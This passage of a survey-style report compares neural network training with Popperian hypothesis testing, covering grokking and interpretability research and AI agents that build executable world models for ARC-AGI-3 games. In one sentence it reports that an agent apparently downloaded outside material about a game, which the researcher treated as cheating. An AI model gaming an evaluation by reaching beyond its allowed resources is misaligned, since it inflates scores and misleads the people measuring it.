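There are two objections to the distinction between adjusting weights and testing rules. Some philosophers argue that training a network is already conjecture and refutation, with each new setting of the weights as a conjecture. Other researchers have found recognisable rules inside trained networks, although nobody wrote them and training never tested them one by one.

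### Every weight setting as a hypothesis

*A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks* (Buchholz and Raidl, 2022) starts from the philosopher Imre Lakatos's refinement of Popper's view. Lakatos held that scientists abandon a theory when a better one is available, not merely because an observation conflicts with it.

Training looks similar. The current weights amount to one prediction rule, and a training step produces new weights that amount to a rival rule. Each rule has an average loss over the training data, called its empirical risk. If the new rule's empirical risk is lower, on this account the old rule is falsified and the new one replaces it.

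The gradient step from 3x − 2 to 3.6x − 1.8 fits this description. It lowers the average loss over the three points (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9) from 0.67 to 0.43, so the second line falsifies the first. Yet the first line passes through two of the points, and the second passes through only one.

Buchholz and Raidl draw three further parallels. Scientists take their instruments for granted while they test a theory, and engineers likewise fix a network's wiring before training. Popper required a reproducible effect before a theory counts as refuted, and averaging over many examples similarly limits the influence of a single faulty one. Popper also advised replacing a refuted hypothesis with the simplest one that fits, because simple hypotheses are easier to refute. For example, refuting the claim that a law is a straight line takes at least three points, while refuting a parabola takes at least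 four. Gradient descent likewise often settles on small weights, many of them close to zero, even when nothing in the loss rewards this. Parts of the network then have little effect, so the rule it learns is less complex than the wiring allows.

They also concede important differences. A scientist looks for new observations that might refute a theory, whereas a network usually trains on a fixed set of examples. Popper wanted bold conjectures, and it isn't clear what would make a setting of the weights bold. They suggest that engineers could narrow the gap by continually giving networks new and difficult data.

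A more important difference is that ordinary gradient descent adopts the new rule without comparing it with the old one. It calculates a slope, moves the weights and continues from wherever they end up. With a learning rate of 0.25, the step on (3, 9) would have moved the line's prediction from 7 to 12 and increased the error from 2 to 3, and the learner would have kept the worse line. An engineer can save the best version so far, but that is an addition to the method.

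### Variation and selection

Nielson and Elton (2021), in *Induction, Popper, and machine learning*, make a broader claim that draws on the work of Donald Campbell, who argued that all growth of knowledge comes from producing variants and keeping the better ones. One of Campbell's examples is a paramecium, a single-celled organism that tries different directions when blocked and keeps going in the first clear one.

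On this view, deep learning consists of two nested searches. In the inner search, gradient descent measures the loss, calculates its slope and tries a better set of weights. In the outer search, an engineer tries different settings, such as the learning rate, and keeps those that work best. Nielson and Elton find the same pattern in chess programs, route planners and most other algorithms in a leading AI textbook.

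They also looked for exceptions and found one that applies to the straight-line learner. Gradient descent takes many small steps to reach the line that best fits the three points, y = 4x − 10/3. A standard formula gives the same line in one calculation, without trying any others. So a learner can reach the same rule with or without variation and selection, and Campbell's claim that knowledge always requires them appears to be false.

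Masrani (updated 2023), in *An exchange with Bruce Nielson*, objects that the scheme is so loose that it fits any algorithm. Nielson and Elton had offered the naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical method, as another exception. But this classifier scores each possible label and returns the one with the highest score, which one could also describe as trying variants and keeping the best. Under the test Masrani proposes, the scheme is only a metaphor if a program written to follow it would be identical to the algorithm it is supposed to explain.

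Masrani also sees no conflict between Popper and machine learning. Popper described an "inductive machine" that counts coloured metal balls as they roll out of a pipe and detects regularities in their order. He thought such a machine could learn from experience because its builders had arranged a world in which counting works. But the machine couldn't discover by counting whether it was in such a world.

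Nielson replied that the paper was meant to test Campbell's theory, not to promote it. Elton fully accepted the criticisms and agreed that the framework was still too general to yield anything interesting. The exchange therefore gives little support to the idea that the two ways of learning are the same. Calling a gradient step a conjecture does not change how the program handles an unfamiliar input or corrects a mistake.

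### Is fitting the same as explaining?

A year before that paper, Elton (2020), in *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*, had stressed the difference between fitting data and explaining them. The physicist David Deutsch holds that good explanations are "hard to vary". According to one Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter is sad. A storyteller could replace Demeter with another god, or change the reason for the sadness, and the story would account for the seasons equally well. The modern explanation relies on the tilt of the Earth's axis, and the rest follows from geometry, so little in it could be changed without losing its account of the seasons.

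Elton distinguishes internal variability, which is how much one can change a model without changing its predictions, from external variability, which is how much one must change it to fit new data. Large networks have high internal variability, since networks trained from different starting weights can be equally accurate but work differently inside. Elton suggests that the human brain mostly fits flexible models to sensory data, but that people can also invent explanations that they must discard entirely if experience contradicts them.

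Suppose the third point had been (3, 8) instead of (3, 9). That would have refuted the rule x², which has nothing to adjust. The weights in the formula ax² + bx + c would have changed to give 0.5x² + 1.5x − 1, which fits all three points. By Deutsch's standard, x² is hard to vary and the formula with three weights is easy to vary. But when the third point is (3, 9), both learners arrive at x². So whether a rule is hard to vary depends on which alternatives the learner would have accepted, and we can't tell this from the final rule. Elton acknowledges that the idea needs a specified set of alternatives, and that nobody had yet turned it into a workable measure.

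Elton's further prediction, that some kinds of extrapolation would always be beyond deep learning, now looks too strong. Gradient descent trained the controllers that could multiply numbers far longer than those in their examples, although their designers chose a suitable form for them.

In *Machine Guessing*, the philosopher Miller argues more sharply against learning from examples. He says an event is so complex that there are any number of ways to generalise from it, and the event doesn't show which is right. Experience can therefore only exclude hypotheses that somebody has already guessed, never suggest new ones. Miller concludes that learning machines may be impressive engineering but shed no light on scientific method.

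Gradient descent doesn't fit this view well. Miller writes that all an organism can learn from a failed action is that it made a mistake. But from the point (3, 9), the straight-line learner also learned that its prediction was too low by 2 and that w should rise three times as much as b. Miller could fairly reply that the point had this meaning only because somebody had already guessed the formula wx + b. That would still mean that a guess and an observation together can indicate the next guess, as well as rule out the current one.

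Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, asks whether a learner can leave its hypothesis class, the set of functions it can represent, rather than how it moves within it. A language model's architecture, its vocabulary and the length of text it can read determine this set. Training adjusts the weights to select a function from the set. Some errors are therefore "unreachable", because no function in the set would correct them, however much data the model receives.

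Thomas's main example is cause and effect. Recordings may show that storms follow a fall in a barometer's reading. This could be because low readings cause storms, or because a drop in air pressure causes both. Pushing the needle down by hand would cause a storm only if the first explanation were true. Without further assumptions, no amount of passive recording can show which explanation is right.

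This is a limit on the data and the hypothesis class, so it also applies to explicit rules. A program that tests rules built from "head", "tail" and "reverse" can't find a rule outside that class. The limit is also less restrictive than Thomas suggests, because a language model with fixed weights can write a Python program for a rule that the network itself could not compute reliably. Thomas also argues that language models only appear to create knowledge, because people choose the questions, criticise the answers and save the successes. That argument is harder to defend now that AI systems have solved open mathematical problems.

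### Applying the three marks

The start of this report described three features that separate hypothesis testing from weight adjustment. In hypothesis testing, someone can state a rule separately from the learner, the rule passes or fails a test as a whole, and rejecting it leaves other rules unchanged.

A set of weights partly meets the first condition. Anyone can copy the numbers to another computer and run them, but nobody can work out by hand what a billion numbers imply. The weights also partly meet the second condition. As Buchholz and Raidl say, empirical risk measures the error of the whole rule, but training then divides the correction among the weights.

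It fails the third because, in ordinary training, the learner has only one rule at a time and makes the next by altering it, so there are no others to leave unchanged. The learner also keeps no record of its earlier settings. Miller notes that an organism improves its knowledge only if it can recognise a new conjecture as different from the failed one, and otherwise it may repeat the mistake.

The falsificationist account is therefore right that training is a form of trial and error. But training a single set of weights does not give the learner rival hypotheses that all fit the data, which it needs to notice that the data leave a question open. Nor does it give the learner separate rules, which it needs to correct one mistake without disturbing other answers.

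### A network that learned to add on a clock

The second objection concerns what training produces. In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries in arithmetic tables. In one run, the network got nearly all the training entries right within about 1,000 steps, but took close to a million steps to do as well on the missing ones. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

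Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out what had happened inside one such network. The network learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 7 hours after 8 o'clock is 3 o'clock. This network's clock had 113 hours, which gives 12,769 possible pairs of numbers to add, and the network trained on about 30% of them.

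It had learned to add angles. On the 12-hour clock, 8 corresponds to an angle of 240° and 7 to 210°. Together they make 450°, which is one full turn plus 90°, the position of 3. The network represented each number by the sine and cosine of an angle, and combined them with school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

It then gave each possible answer a score, the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The right answer gets 1, the highest possible score, but with 113 hours an answer that is off by one gets 0.998, which is too close. The network avoided this problem by using five circles at once, on which each hour covers 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 of the circle's 113 steps. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

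Several kinds of evidence support this account. The network's representations of the numbers consisted almost entirely of waves with a few frequencies. A formula built from the five cosines accounted for about 95% of the variation in its output scores. When the researchers removed the five frequencies from the calculation, the network's performance collapsed, but when they removed the others, it improved slightly. An explanation that only resembled the network's behaviour would probably have failed this last test.

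The researchers then followed the rule through training. For roughly the first 1,400 steps, the network memorised its examples. Over the next 8,000, it gradually built the trigonometric method, but its answers to unfamiliar sums remained poor. It lost the memorised answers and became accurate on new sums only in the next phase, which ended at about step 14,000. Training penalised large weights, and memorising thousands of separate answers requires more weight than computing them with a few waves.

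A sudden jump in accuracy can hide gradual progress, as psychologists suspected in the card-sorting experiments. Such a jump therefore doesn't show that a learner has switched from one whole hypothesis to another.

The result also shows that gradient descent can produce a rule that a person can state, without anyone proposing it. During the middle phase, the network contained both a memorised table and a general method, whose influence changed gradually, rather like that of the weighted programs in PoE-World. Still, the rule is harder to reuse than an explicit one. A programmer can change a 113-hour clock to a 97-hour clock by editing one number, whereas the network would need more training.

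The task does not determine the rule either. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that small changes to a network's design could lead it to a different method for the same sums. The second method starts from the midpoint between two positions on the circle instead of multiplying sines and cosines. An observer who saw only the answers might not notice the difference.

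### How readable are single neurons?

Language models handle much messier tasks than modular addition. Researchers long thought that the individual neurons in these models (the units whose outputs the weights combine) would be hard to interpret because each one responds to several unrelated things. A common solution is to train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses the neurons' activity as a combination of a few "features" that are easier to label. In 2020, Elton doubted Christopher Olah's suggestion that larger networks would eventually form "crisp abstractions".

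Recent work suggests that a language model's calculations can be described with fewer neurons than people thought. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that they needed about as few neurons as autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement. In another task, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small groups of neurons represented separate steps, such as going from the city to the state, and changing their activity changed the answer.

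These findings show that networks are more readable than people usually assume, but even a neuron with one clear job represents only a concept that a rule can use, such as "this city is in Texas". To find the rule, researchers also have to work out how neurons combine, as Arora and colleagues did for particular tasks.

However, a network can behave as if it followed one clean rule without containing one. Thomas cites work by Kumar and colleagues (2025) on two networks that produced the same outputs but had very different internal structures. One was trained by gradient descent and the other evolved in an open-ended search. In the trained network, information about a single concept was split into redundant pieces, and pieces with different functions interfered with one another. Thomas thinks this kind of structure causes catastrophic forgetting.

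### Is training a search for short programs?

If networks do form rules, one explanation is that gradient descent in effect searches for simple programs. *Deep learning as program synthesis* (Furman, 2026) defends this hypothesis, citing grokking as part of the evidence. The ideal behind it is Solomonoff induction, which no computer can carry out in full. It considers every possible program, keeps those that reproduce the data and gives more weight to shorter ones.

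*Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, by Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry, discusses how ordinary training might approximate Solomonoff induction. If every program is 100 bits long, a function that needs only 10 of those bits leaves the other 90 free, so 2⁹⁰ programs compute it. Only 2⁸⁰ programs compute a function that needs 20 bits, so a program chosen at random is 1,024 times as likely to compute the first function.

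Something similar may hold for weights. If a unit's output has no effect on the rest of the network, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the function the network computes. Functions that need few units then fill a larger share of all possible weight settings than functions that need many, so a learner is more likely to end up with one of them. Lucius calls this account deliberately oversimplified.

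Dmitry objects that what a network learns depends even more on what gradient descent can find. The standard counterexample is parity. Each input consists of, say, 30 random bits, and the label is 1 if an odd number of bits in some hidden group of ten are on, and 0 otherwise. The rule is short, but a guess that includes nine of the ten right bits is correct only half the time, the same as a guess that includes none, so gradient descent has no slope to follow towards the right rule.

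A learner that discards explicit rules when they conflict with the examples does not have this difficulty. There are about 30 million possible groups of ten, and each example rules out about half of those that remain, so 30 examples are usually enough. The learner can use basic algebra to find the right group without listing them all.

Furman partly accepts this point, writing that gradient descent has access only to the program it currently implements and its close neighbours. A search for short programs may therefore describe where training tends to end, but training still isn't hypothesis testing, because no step examines a complete program and rejects it. Dmitry notes that a trained network with some grasp of language and logic could still solve parity in another way, and a language model can write the algebra as code.

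### How readable is an explicit program?

Anyone who knows the programming language can follow an explicit program line by line, run it on a new case and see which line produced a wrong answer. A reader can find the remaining fault in PatchWorld's maze program this way.

These advantages shrink as programs grow. Each of PoE-World's short programs is easy to understand, but a reader who finds the rule "the player dies on touching a skull" doesn't yet know whether another rule with more weight will override it.

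Names can also mislead. Avidan and Feitelson (2017), in *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, asked nine professional developers to work out what six pieces of real code did. Some saw the original variable names and others saw single letters. For three of the six pieces, the original names did not help significantly, because they were poor or misleading. Programs written by language models have the same weakness, as the unused "belief" fields in PatchWorld's household program showed.

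A reader also can't tell from a rule's text where the rule came from. When a language model proposes a rule for spotting fake hotel reviews, the rule could come from the examples it was given or from its earlier training. If the model then answers without running the rule, its answers may not follow the rule.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) measured how much people gain from seeing a rule. In a series of experiments, 3,800 participants saw a model's estimates of apartment prices and then made their own. The model was a weighted sum. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the result, and the display showed either two or eight features.

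People who could see the weights of a two-feature model were better at predicting its output. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely, and seeing the weights made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes. The researchers suspect that the extra detail overloaded them. So a readable rule can help people predict a system without helping them correct it, at least when they have to judge each case quickly and can't edit the rule. The experiments didn't test programmers repairing code, who can edit it.

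### Getting a rule out of a network

Someone has to reconstruct a network's rule before anyone can read it. Researchers did this by hand for a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition, a task they fully understood.

Michaud, Liao and colleagues automated the process for small networks in *Opening the AI black box*. Their method, MIPS, starts with a recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time and updates an internal state. MIPS converts the network's continuous states into a finite set of discrete ones, then turns the learned algorithm into Python code. They tested it on 62 algorithmic tasks that such networks can learn and compared it with asking GPT-4 to write a program.

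| Result | Tasks (of 62) |
|---|---|
| Solved by both MIPS and GPT-4 | 19 |
| Solved by MIPS only | 13 |
| Solved by GPT-4 only | 11 |
| Solved by neither | 19 |

MIPS recovered a program for about half the tasks. For the other 30, a network could learn the task, but MIPS couldn't produce a correct program from it. MIPS succeeded on 13 tasks where GPT-4 failed, possibly because it doesn't rely on a language model that has seen human code. The networks were tiny compared with a language model.

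An account of a larger network is usually partial. Even for a very small network, the formula for modular addition left about 5% of the variation in the scores unexplained. A circuit of 100 neurons may control how a model makes verbs agree in test sentences without explaining what the model does with unusual ones. Unlike the text of a program, which is what the computer executes, a description of a network is separate from the network itself and can differ from what the network does.

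Such a description is an explicit hypothesis about the network. Researchers can test it by running the extracted code and the network on the same new inputs, and any difference in output is a counterexample.

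## Do capable AI agents still gain from writing their hypotheses down?

An AI agent in an unfamiliar environment can write its guesses about how the environment works as a program and test them, as PatchWorld and PoE-World do. A strong language model might instead work out the rules in its own reasoning, which could make maintaining a program wasted effort. Researchers have mainly used ARC-AGI-3, a set of games released in March 2026, to study whether the program helps.

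### Games without instructions

The original ARC puzzles come with examples of the hidden rule, but in ARC-AGI-3 the player has to produce the examples by acting. Each of the 135 games shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and offers a few actions, with no explanation of what they do or how to win. In the game ft09, for instance, clicking a square changes it to the next colour in a fixed order, and the player wins by matching the colours that neighbouring squares indicate. A new player knows neither rule and can click any of 4,096 cells. Every game has several levels, and later levels often add rules. The 25 public games have 183 levels.

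The score, called Relative Human Action Efficiency, depends on how many actions the player needs. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Memento 3*, give the formula for one completed level:

efficiency = (human actions ÷ agent's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the human figure, which is roughly that of a median first-time player, gets 0.25 for that level. Each level is weighted by its number, so level 2 counts twice as much as level 1 and level 3 counts three times as much. In a three-level game, an agent that matches the human figure on level 1, needs twice as many actions on level 2, and never finishes level 3 scores (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0)/6, or 25%. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so the maximum is 100%. The scale is demanding for people too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on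 the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) puts the average human tester at about 48%.

An agent can reason, write code and simulate moves without losing points, because only actions in the game affect its score. It is therefore worth using a lot of computation to build an accurate model of the game.

### Seeing an effect and missing the rule

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded attempts by two leading models of spring 2026. On games that ARC Prize has not made public, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 0.18%.

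Most often, a model noticed what an action did but didn't infer a general rule from it. In one game, Opus knew by its fourth step that one action rotated a container, and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint. But it never worked out that it could reproduce the target picture by turning the container the right way and then dipping it. The models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5, for example, played a key-matching game as if it were Breakout.

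Winning a level could reinforce a false theory. Opus finished the first level of another game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character, because the level was easy enough to win anyway. The second level required the real rule, which involved pushing and matching shapes, but Opus kept its false theory and never recovered. ARC Prize concludes that Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea without committing to it.

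Some of these apparent failures to form and test hypotheses may have been failures of memory, since a model that can't remember why it believed something will struggle to revise that belief. OpenAI found that ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connected the model to the game, discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long histories, the score of a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

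### An agent that tests its own program

*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, May 2026) describes an agent that has to write its theory of each game as an executable world model. The agent is a language model running in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. It starts each game with empty templates, which it fills in with a program that predicts the effect of each action, another that converts between the picture and an internal description of the game, and a planner that searches for a winning sequence of moves.

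A verifier then replays every recorded attempt through the agent's program. At each step, it compares the predicted picture with the real one and counts even one wrong cell as a mismatch. When the agent has a plan, another program carries it out one action at a time and stops as soon as a prediction fails. The agent also receives regular prompts to simplify its code by replacing special cases with general rules.

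As in earlier systems that used a language model to propose hypotheses, the model's weights are fixed, so everything the agent learns about a particular game is in its code, notes and conversation. Here, replay determines which hypotheses are kept.

With GPT-5.5, the agent completed 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.12%. With the older GPT-5.4, it completed eight and scored 41.29%. GPT-5.5 alone had scored 0.43% on the hidden games, but those are harder, so comparing that score with 58.12% overstates the benefit of the agent's design. In an earlier test, one agent had apparently downloaded outside material about a game, so Rodionov removed the games' names and cut off general internet access in the later version to prevent cheating.

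### Which parts of the agent helped?

The May agent combined several ideas, so its score couldn't show which of them mattered. In July, Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four versions, each of which adds something to the one before:

- The text-only agent keeps a written description of the game.
- The executable agent must also maintain a program that models the game, in any form it likes.
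- The simplification agent also receives prompts to make its model simpler and more general.
- The verification agent also receives fixed templates, programs that replay past moves, and instructions to reproduce every recorded picture exactly.

Each version played all 25 public games once with each of two models at two levels of reasoning effort. The table gives the average scores.

| Model and effort | Text only | Executable | With simplification | With verification |
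|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 | 33.54 | 30.60 | 39.16 |
| GPT-5.4, highest | 40.67 | 44.72 | 53.10 | 53.72 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 | 51.16 | 58.35 | 65.64 |
| GPT-5.5, highest | 72.51 | 69.70 | 73.09 | 74.78 |

Writing the hypothesis as a program didn't help by itself. The executable agent did worse than the text-only agent in three of the four rows, by nearly eight points in one. Rodionov suggests that building a simulator took effort away from playing the game. Simplification then raised scores by between three and eight points in three rows but lowered the score of the weakest combination. Repeated rewriting may hurt performance when an agent doesn't yet have a stable theory to simplify.

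The verification agent came first in every row, leading the next best by 0.6 to 6.8 points. It also used the most computation, between 1.8 and 3.3 times as much as the text-only agent by Rodionov's weighted count of tokens.

Using a better model usually made a larger difference than changing the agent version. Moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 added 18 to 32 points, depending on the version and effort, while the best and worst versions with the same model and effort were 5 to 14 points apart. At the highest effort, the text-only agent with GPT-5.5 beat the verification agent with GPT-5.4 by almost 19 points.

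### How firm are these differences?

Each agent played each game only once, so luck could matter a great deal. With GPT-5.5 at the highest effort, the verification agent scored 4.76 on a game where it scored between 48 and 100 in the other three settings. A score of 100 on that game would have raised its average by 3.8 points, more than its lead over the text-only agent. In a batch of runs that Rodionov discarded because of a computer failure, the verification agent used 1,008 actions on a level that takes people about 61.

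The consistent ranking is better evidence than any single margin. If the four versions were equally good, the verification agent would come first in all four rows by chance only about once in 256 times.

The cause of the advantage is less clear. The verification agent received templates and ready-made tools as well as the instruction to check its program, and Rodionov never tested verification without simplification. All four agents could run Python, so the study doesn't compare agents that use code with agents that can't. The "text-only" agent could write a short script whenever it needed one, but it didn't have to maintain a complete simulator.

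### When the model is stronger

Rodionov repeated the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, using slightly improved versions of the text-only and verification agents.

| Effort | Agent | Score | Levels completed (of 183) | Actions in the game | Weighted tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | Text only | 92.34 | 178 | not comparable | 32.3 |
| Very high | Verification | 98.97 | 183 | 8,347 | 90.8 |
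| Maximum | Text only | 95.97 | 183 | 10,111 | 30.6 |
| Maximum | Verification | 98.77 | 183 | 7,758 | 103.5 |

At maximum effort, the text-only agent completed every public level with 41% fewer actions than the human total of 17,135. A strong enough model therefore didn't need a permanent simulator, prompts to simplify or exact replay to finish these games. At the same effort, the verification agent needed 23% fewer actions than the text-only agent but used more than three times the computation. The extra computation would be worthwhile when actions take a lot of resources or are hard to undo, but not when they take few.

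Other researchers tested the same model with different software. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes an agent that writes and runs Python. The agent saved executable model code in 22 of the 25 games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, a system in which the model writes each game's mechanism as a program, tests it and plans with it.

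| What GPT-5.6 Sol had to work with | Score on the public games (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard harness, reasoning discarded | 13.3 |
| Reasoning kept and long histories summarised | 38.3 |
| NVIDIA's agent | 85.1 |
| Schema | 95.4 |
| Rodionov's text-only agent, maximum effort | 96.0 |
| Rodionov's verification agent, maximum effort | 98.8 |

Most of the improvement appears in set-ups that don't require a tested world model. Keeping the model's reasoning accounts for 25 points. Rodionov's text-only agent, which could also save files and run code, scored a further 58 points higher. Adding the simulator, simplification and verification together gained another three points. The set-ups being compared differ in many ways, however, and Schema kept the better of two scores on games where its first attempt fell below 80.

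GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the public games, so their training may have included material about the games. Rodionov hid the games' names, but a model could still recognise a game from its pictures.

### Deciding what to try next

Replay tests a hypothesis against moves the agent has already made. It doesn't help the agent choose a move that would reveal something new, and an agent that never tries the right experiment may never learn the rule it needs.

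*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) addresses this by keeping three records of each game. The first describes vague ideas and open questions in ordinary language. The second is a Python program containing the rules that are definite enough to run, and the system repairs it whenever a prediction fails. The third counts the outcomes of each action the agent tried, grouped by type of object and situation.

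The counts show where the agent knows least. Each combination gets a priority of

1 − (times the commonest result occurred) ÷ (1 + number of tries)

An untried combination has a priority of 1. The priority falls to 0.5 after one try and to 0.2 after four tries with the same result. After eight tries split evenly between two results, it is still 0.56. These games involve no chance, so mixed results mean that the agent has overlooked something, such as a colour that changes what a click does. The system then looks for a distinction that separates the two results. It uses disagreement much as a KWIK learner does, but responds by running an experiment instead of abstaining.

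Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% alone. OPINE-World, using the same model, scored 78.4% and completed 20 of the 25 public games. Without the counts, OPINE-World scored 58.2% and completed 12. In several games, this version repeated familiar moves and never tested an essential object. Trying objects at random didn't solve the problem and often disrupted a good plan. The 20-point gain from better experiments is larger than any gain from verification in Rodionov's study, although the two studies used different models.

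The written description also helped. When Courtis and colleagues removed it and kept only the program, the agent needed more actions and rounds of repair early in a game, when it still understood little. An early observation may support several explanations, and a program has to implement one of them.

### Rules that fit every past move

In an example from Zhao and colleagues, every wall the agent has seen is in column 7. "A box stops at a wall" and "a box stops at column 7" fit the record equally well, so both remain in the version space. Their predictions differ only when a wall appears in another column.

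An agent that plans with a false rule may also never see a counterexample, if its plans lead only through situations where the rule happens to be right. It may then miss a shorter route to its goal, or the only one.

Zhao and colleagues' system, Memento 3, keeps a numbered rulebook in English next to the program. When a prediction fails, the language model attributes the failure either to the rule or to the code that implements it, which is a practical answer to part of the Duhem–Quine problem. The system accepts a revision only if the new program reproduces the entire record and the language model judges that it matches the rulebook. The second check is less reliable because no program can test whether code means the same as an English sentence.

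An extended version keeps several rulebooks and programs at once. It picks one of their plans at random, carries it out, and checks all the programs against what happens. Exploration therefore follows different theories at different times, and a plan based on one theory can produce an observation that refutes another. The version with a single rulebook already scored 100% on the public games, using 44% as many actions as humans, so keeping several could not raise the overall score on these games.

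### What agents keep and what they throw away

*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) examines the files that agents wrote during seven runs. In the best run, an agent using Opus 5 completed all 183 levels and scored 99.95%. The agents wrote both scripts and prose notes, and treated the two very differently.

Across the seven runs, the agents neither reused nor rewrote 74% of the scripts from earlier levels. The code they kept was usually general. In one game, the agent's simulator for level 6 used five existing functions that described the rules, and the agent replaced four that described the previous level.

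The agents never deleted a claim from their notes. In one game, an agent first described its character as two cells wide, then "corrected" this to one cell, and 80 actions later restored the original description. All three statements stayed in the file. This did little damage because the agent could always check the complete log of its moves. An older agent kept only prose notes, so it had no log to check. It guessed that a bar on the screen showed a limit on its moves, filed the guess under "confirmed mechanics", and treated it as fact from then on.

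The most serious errors came from statements that were true on one level and false on the next. In a game with mirrored controls, the direction that brought two markers together reversed between levels, and three agents kept using the old direction. Two of them then rewrote their scripts to check the direction on each new level, and at the next reversal they found the right value within a few actions. The third changed only the stored value and got it wrong again. Replaying the old level could not have exposed the mistake, because the old value was correct there.

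### How much depends on the proposer?

Wu and colleagues also ran their system with Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open model, and it scored between 7% and 8% in three runs. The runs used different prompts and limits, so the difference in models may not explain the whole gap with Opus 5. But the small model completed at most 42 levels even though it had the same access to a full log and executable scripts.

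*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes another agent that gained little from checking its predictions. The agent can attach a prediction program to a sequence of up to 100 moves, and the system compares each prediction with the result. The agent's score on hidden games rose from 5.14 to 5.65 after a change that both introduced this check and merged its separate tools for coding and acting. With scores this low, the agent probably lacked good hypotheses to check.

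### The strongest models of late 2026

The strongest models now write explicit rules without being required to. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports that the model described game mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the game and plan moves. On the semi-private games, which ARC Prize doesn't publish, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which let it carry forward notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with a harness that also preserved its reasoning between moves.

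These results come from games that weren't public, which removes one limit of Rodionov's study. They also suggest that a model that remembers its own reasoning can do without an external verifier, because it can compare its expectations with each new picture. They don't show whether the model would have needed fewer actions with a verifier, or how closely its moves followed the rules it wrote.

By December, according to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with its reasoning preserved and 70.3% with the standard harness. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%. The 30-point gap between Astra's scores suggests that its written notes left out much of what it had worked out. A method that avoids this loss in another way won first prize for research papers in the 2026 contest. It stores everything the model saw and did and lets the model search the record with code,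 so the model can test a later hypothesis against evidence that seemed unimportant at the time.
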